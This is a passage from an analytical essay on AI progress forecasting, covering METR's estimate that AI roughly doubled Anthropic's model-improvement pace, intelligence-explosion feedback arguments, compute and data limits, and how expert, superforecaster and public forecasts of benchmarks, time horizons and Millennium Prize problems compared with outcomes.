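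By the fourth year, reinforcement learning would need more compute than the company has. From then on, the compute used for it can grow only as fast as the total compute budget, and progress should return to roughly its old pace. The forecasters expected the slowdown to begin in 2026 and finish in 2027. They expected the gains to remain, so two years at the faster rate would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied.

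Progress had not slowed by late 2026. METR's updated chart showed time horizons still doubling about every 3.6 months in November. On Epoch's index, the record score rose at about 15 points a year between December 2025 and June 2026. Epoch collected the data for its trend line on September 1. GPT-6 Astra, released within days of that date, scored 166, compared with about 165 on the extended trend line.

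A slowdown in 2027 is still possible, because the date depends on what share of the compute budget reinforcement learning started with, which outsiders don't know. If it started at 0.1% instead of 1%, companies could keep multiplying it by ten for almost two years longer. Better training methods may also have replaced some of the growth in compute. Or AI systems, which now do much of the work of building new ones, may have become the main driver of progress.

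### AI's contribution to AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at that possibility. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models, which the team did not try itself.

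METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

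Epoch's public scores allow a rough check of METR's estimate. Anthropic's best score rose by 20 points in the 19 months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 13 points a year. It then rose by nearly 16 points in the eight months to Fable 5, or about 22 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. This supports METR's estimate but doesn't make it more precise, because each rate depends on just two models, whose scores are uncertain by a few points.

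A single large jump could produce the same numbers as a lasting increase in speed. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Mythos Preview landed 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above. If Mythos did well mainly because it was a bigger model, the extra speed might not last. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the newer unreleased models METR saw made a lasting change look more plausible. METR also noted that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could exaggerate the increase.

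METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI was still mostly assisting people and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs of this.

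Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, but the same details would also be the most useful to forecasters.

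The assessment also matters for the early warnings in developers' safety policies. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So even Anthropic's own experts, with all the data, may have been unable to tell when the threshold was crossed.

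### From faster work to faster progress

Some estimates of AI's effect on research are much larger, but they measure the work done rather than its results. In informal polls at Anthropic, the average answer from staff was that the best internal model made them 12 times faster. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates from Anthropic's figure that each researcher's effective output has more than doubled, assuming that the code is as good as before. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree with the assumptions. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months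 later.

Model progress speeds up by less than these numbers because research has other steps. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instant, the researcher would only work twice as fast. Experiments would still have to wait for chips, and many would fail. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and says compute may limit progress more over time. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

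### Whether the loop could run away

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. The strength of this feedback determines whether it fades or grows. Suppose each 1% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further *g*% improvement, which leads to another in the same proportion. The total improvement is 1/(1 − *g*)% if *g* is below 1, and the process sustains itself once *g* reaches 1, as the neutron chain reaction did in Fermi's reactor.

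Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplified formula, that would put *g* between 0.1 and 0.2, so each 1% improvement would grow to between 1.11% and 1.25%. He argues that ideas get harder to find as a field advances and that companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. In September, he also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate doesn't refute his argument, since a loop too weak to run away can still double the speed of research, but it suggests that the effect is not small.

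Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. It considered systems that handle the whole cycle of AI development, from choosing a question to testing the finished model. Naam also considers full automation, but he bases his estimate on current data. The disagreement depends on whether the feedback gets much stronger once no step has to wait for a person. Current data can't settle this because people still choose the research directions.

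Each cycle takes time, even in a strong feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can approach infinity by a finite date only if the time per cycle rapidly approaches zero. If the first generation of models takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into 24 months. If every generation takes at least three months because of training and testing, only a finite number fit into any given period. Progress could still be faster than exponential, so ruling out hyperbolic growth does not make a straight-line forecast reliable.

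### Text, chips and power

Both drivers need inputs that could run short. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text existed and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning eases this limit because the model writes its own attempts, but it needs new problems with checkable answers.

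In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that supplies of chips and electricity would allow training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade. Its long-run trend implies that the largest runs in early 2026 use roughly 10²⁷ operations. That leaves room for a 200-fold increase, which would take just under four years if compute grows fourfold a year and nearly five if it triples each year.

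Money could run out sooner, though so far revenue growth has been speeding up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate would have risen even if neither company sped up.

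### Who foresaw the change, and what would warn of another

Several people foresaw the methods behind the 2024 change. In 2021, Andy Jones used the board game Hex to show that a program can trade compute used in training for compute used during play. In 2023, Amodei said he would turn to reinforcement learning if pretraining stalled. Three months before the release of o1, Aschenbrenner wrote that he expected large gains from letting models think for longer. None of them said when the change would come or how much faster progress would become, and nobody else seems to have either.

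They reasoned from games and from experience with models, not from a theory of scaling or mechanisms found inside a network. The theories of why loss falls cover only pretraining, so they could not have predicted the effect of a different kind of training. Knowledge of mechanisms might have helped. If researchers had found that pretrained models contained procedures for checking their work but rarely used them, they would have had reason to expect quick gains from rewarding that behaviour. Even without looking inside, they could have compared a model's best attempts with its typical one. Where the best are much better, reinforcement learning has room to improve the model. The model that reached 50% on the MATH benchmark in 2022 did so by voting among 64 attempts, so it could already find more correct answers than it usually gave.

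The next acceleration might first appear in small experiments, as a new training method whose results improve steeply while it still uses a tiny share of the compute. Signs of a slowdown would be reinforcement learning taking up a large part of the compute budget, training runs ending near their fitted ceilings, and answers needing more and more compute for each extra point. Companies could publish how they split their compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering without revealing their methods. They could also publish the date each model first became available to their own staff, which METR used to place unreleased models on the timeline. Without those dates, outsiders learn of a change only when a company releases the model, which may already have spent months helping to build its successor.

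## How past forecasts of human-level performance turned out

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted AI test scores. At the time, the best models solved only a few per cent of the problems in MATH, a set drawn from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it reached about 50%. People have since made many more dated predictions about AI, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasters.

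### Test scores with a fixed deadline

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI outcomes: scores on MATH, on MMLU and on a reading test called QuALITY, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For the olympiad gold, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

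The participants did not underestimate progress in every technology. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions with known answers, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's members typically beat two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. Assuming no change would have failed badly on MATH, so the rules evidently did well because little changed on many of the other questions. The result is therefore weak evidence for forecasting AI by extending trends.

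Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts 421 people made in an AI Digest survey around the end of 2024. Most were early in their careers, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
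|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
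| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters had an advantage over Steinhardt's because OpenAI previewed o3 while their survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 had already passed the median FrontierMath forecast made before the preview. People who answered later forecast much higher scores. Without the preview, the survey would have produced another large underestimate.

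Forecasters' reasons help explain the misses. On Cybench, some relied on how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in scores, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. Many extended a trend to predict revenue and assumed revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate.

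### FrontierMath as a worked example

FrontierMath consists of original problems that can take a specialist hours or days. A program checks the answers, and guessing almost never works. Epoch AI groups the main set into Tiers 1 to 3 by difficulty. The figures below exclude Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems with its own scores.

When the benchmark was new, Epoch AI interviewed three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and an expert on the International Mathematical Olympiad. They expected AI to need several years to solve the hardest problems, according to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys superforecasters, members of the public and 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*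 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the benchmark's Tiers 1 to 3 by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more.

Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that the best model would score 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd reports that the best model reached 94% in September 2026. His forecast was wrong partly because he chose a midpoint between the old trend and the new one, and partly because he thought in percentage points. On a test where models start near zero, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

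The log-odds scale that METR uses for time horizons, ln(p/(1 − p)), corrects for this, and a forecast on it can never pass 100%. A hypothetical forecast from the end of 2025 shows how much it would have helped. The forecaster draws a line through two scores, one from the end of 2024 and the 40.7% from the end of 2025, and extends it by eight months.

The best score at the end of 2024 was 2%, or 24% if the forecaster counted OpenAI's preview of o3. Starting from 2%, the log-odds rise by 3.51 in a year, from −3.89 to −0.38. Adding two-thirds of that gain to −0.38 gives 1.97, which is a score of 88%.

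| Score at the end of 2024 | Forecast for September 2026, in percentages | Forecast in log-odds | Actual score | Share of the error that log-odds remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 88% | 94% | 77% |
| 24% | 52% | 54% | 94% | 4% |

Todd's point about scales therefore explains most of the error in a forecast that starts from 2%, but almost none in one that starts from 24%. Measured from 2%, log-odds rose only 1.3 times as fast in 2026 as in 2025. Measured from 24%, they rose six times as fast, and the remaining error comes from that change in speed. Both starting scores were defensible at the time. Starting from 24% meant treating o3's jump as a one-off, while starting from 2% meant treating it as part of the normal pace, and two scores aren't enough to tell which is right.

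The experts' forecast was too low on any of these readings. Even the slowest of the four lines reaches 75% in early 2028. The panel answered before the 40.7% figure was known, but the median expert evidently expected progress to slow.

### Famous open problems

The largest errors were about unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem was about 2054.

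*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) includes the full question from the 2023 round. It describes a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and the AI has to "solve one without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2023. Respondents estimated when one of the best-funded laboratories could build an AI that does this within a year, if it chose to. Their combined answer was 27 years, or about 2050. If the two rounds are comparable, the expected date moved later during a year of rapid progress.

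In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and in July a mathematician at Anthropic reported that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In September AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Both are Millennium Prize problems. The researchers had expected to wait about 29 years, but the first of these two solutions came after 21 months.

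Survey respondents also got the order wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19, both well before it solved a famous mathematics problem. AI solved the mathematics problem first, and robots still can't wire a house. A forecaster who knows that a survey's dates are too late can move them all earlier, but that doesn't correct their order.

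Survey dates also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how likely an event was by a given year, and the other half in what year it would reach a given probability. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the combined date from 2047 to 2116. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, adds that the published dates depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Even if different wording had halved the 29-year wait, the forecast would still have been more than a decade too late.

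LEAP (2025) set a lower bar, asking whether AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem. It surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off", though an unlikely event doesn't prove a probability wrong. He explains that he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas.

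Some people who followed AI mathematics closely were also cautious until shortly before the breakthroughs. Early in 2026, mathematicians gave models a set of research problems in an exercise called First Proof. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, looked at many of the attempted proofs and thought a few might be right. But he told Scientific American (*Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math*) that the models were also producing "a huge amount of garbage". That summer, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* still described the hardest problems as out of reach. Both assessments fairly described what models had done so far but poorly predicted what they would do a few months later.

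According to Todd, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw the progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but one success doesn't show that he had a reliable method.

### Programming and time horizons

In late 2025, LEAP's panel predicted how well AI models would score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

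A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the hard part had only 15 problems, which makes the miss look smaller. Before GPT-5.2, the leading models had each solved just one, though not all the same one. Each problem was worth almost 7 percentage points, so the progress that the median expert expected in the four years after 2026 came to about three problems. The forecast was still far too low, but a couple of lucky solutions could have changed how it was judged.

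In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters expected 8-hour horizons by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. If 80% horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as recent 50% horizons have, they would grow from 3 hours to 8 in about five months.

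These misses barely changed the panel's view of the long run. In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. When it asked again nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among experts who assumed that AGI would arrive this century, the median forecast was 2050. Forecasters who misjudged a benchmark can reasonably keep their long-run views if benchmarks reveal little about the economy.

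Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, placed third among the 421 participants in the 2025 survey. On January 14, 2026, she forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent faster pace continued. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

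By November, the best models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, which is close to the top of Cotra's January range and well below her revised guess. She may have overcorrected, or METR may have too few long tasks to measure the horizon she had in mind, as she had warned. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully take over AI research and development during 2026. In October, METR assessed Anthropic and found that AI was still mostly assisting people.

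### Dates that came too early

Well-known people have often been wrong in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an anonymous website that grades prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of the eleven on its list. It counted the olympiad gold medal as a hit and the other four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI making radiologists obsolete by 2021
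- Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

Todd judges company leaders more mildly. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18. Neither list is a fair sample, because the website picks the loudest predictions and Todd mostly reviews questions he forecast himself. If events can take up to three times as long as predicted, a six-month forecast may be off by a year, but a four-year forecast could take twelve years to come true. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the main AI companies expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, so most of those dates have not yet passed.

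A 2026 review of forecasts with distant deadlines will find too many underestimates, which makes cautious forecasters look worse than bold ones. A forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 is proved too low as soon as a model scores 76%, but nobody can say that a forecast of AGI by 2029 was too early until 2029 is over. The 2025 survey avoids this problem because all its questions had the same deadline. Its errors went in both directions, although the largest ones on tests and revenue were underestimates.

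*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, came out in April 2025. Todd cites a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimating that progress so far had been 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70 to 90% of that pace, it would do so between late spring 2027 and the beginning of 2028. The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Its largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

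Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts because of that overall pace. It looks less accurate about companies' internal work, where Naam found time horizons far shorter than those in the scenario. The scenario's most disputed claim, that automated research will cause explosive progress, concerns events whose predicted dates haven't arrived.

Forecasts of economic upheaval have done badly. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or total output by now, and there hasn't been one. In the 2025 survey, a few people predicted that more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's main problem, partly because of job losses, but only 0.6% did.

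People did underestimate how quickly customers would adopt AI. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. That is only about 0.3% of the American economy, so a product can sell far better than expected without showing up in national statistics.

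### Who did best

The best forecasters of test scores a year ahead extended recent trends and revised quickly when a new kind of model appeared. Over longer periods, nearly everyone's forecasts were too low. AI experts usually came closer than superforecasters or the public, though superforecasters predicted more progress on 8-hour tasks. Trend followers lost their advantage on questions without a useful trend, such as those about Millennium Prize problems when AI had not yet solved any. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer suggested that the lack of a trend made the Millennium Prize question harder than others. The superforecaster replied that it hadn't felt harder, but that only people's accuracy would show whether it was.

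Forecasting itself is a cleaner test of trend followers against sceptics, because people and AI systems can answer the same questions. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it within one or two. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported a modest gap, with an average error score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extended such trends had long predicted that AI would overtake the best forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

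In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, himself a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

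Cowen and the trend followers were therefore right about the timing, and Silver's estimate was much too long. But Narayanan and Kapoor had made a narrower sceptical prediction, that AI would not *meaningfully outperform* trained forecasters, and a tie with them doesn't refute it. Sceptics have generally done better when they made limited claims like this, or claims about robots and the economy, than when they called an achievement in mathematics or puzzles impossible.

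No forecast described here used knowledge of the mechanisms inside a model. People in the 2025 survey reasoned from past scores, from the tendency of scores to rise faster in the middle of an S-shaped curve, and from which tests companies were trying hardest to improve. Some suggested that SWE-bench suited models trained by reinforcement learning, which is a reason to expect progress but doesn't identify any computation in the model. The median forecast on that test was 7 points too high. AI researchers know more than other people about how models work, yet their survey was off by 28 years on mathematics. Without a forecast based on mechanisms, we can't tell whether one would have been more accurate.
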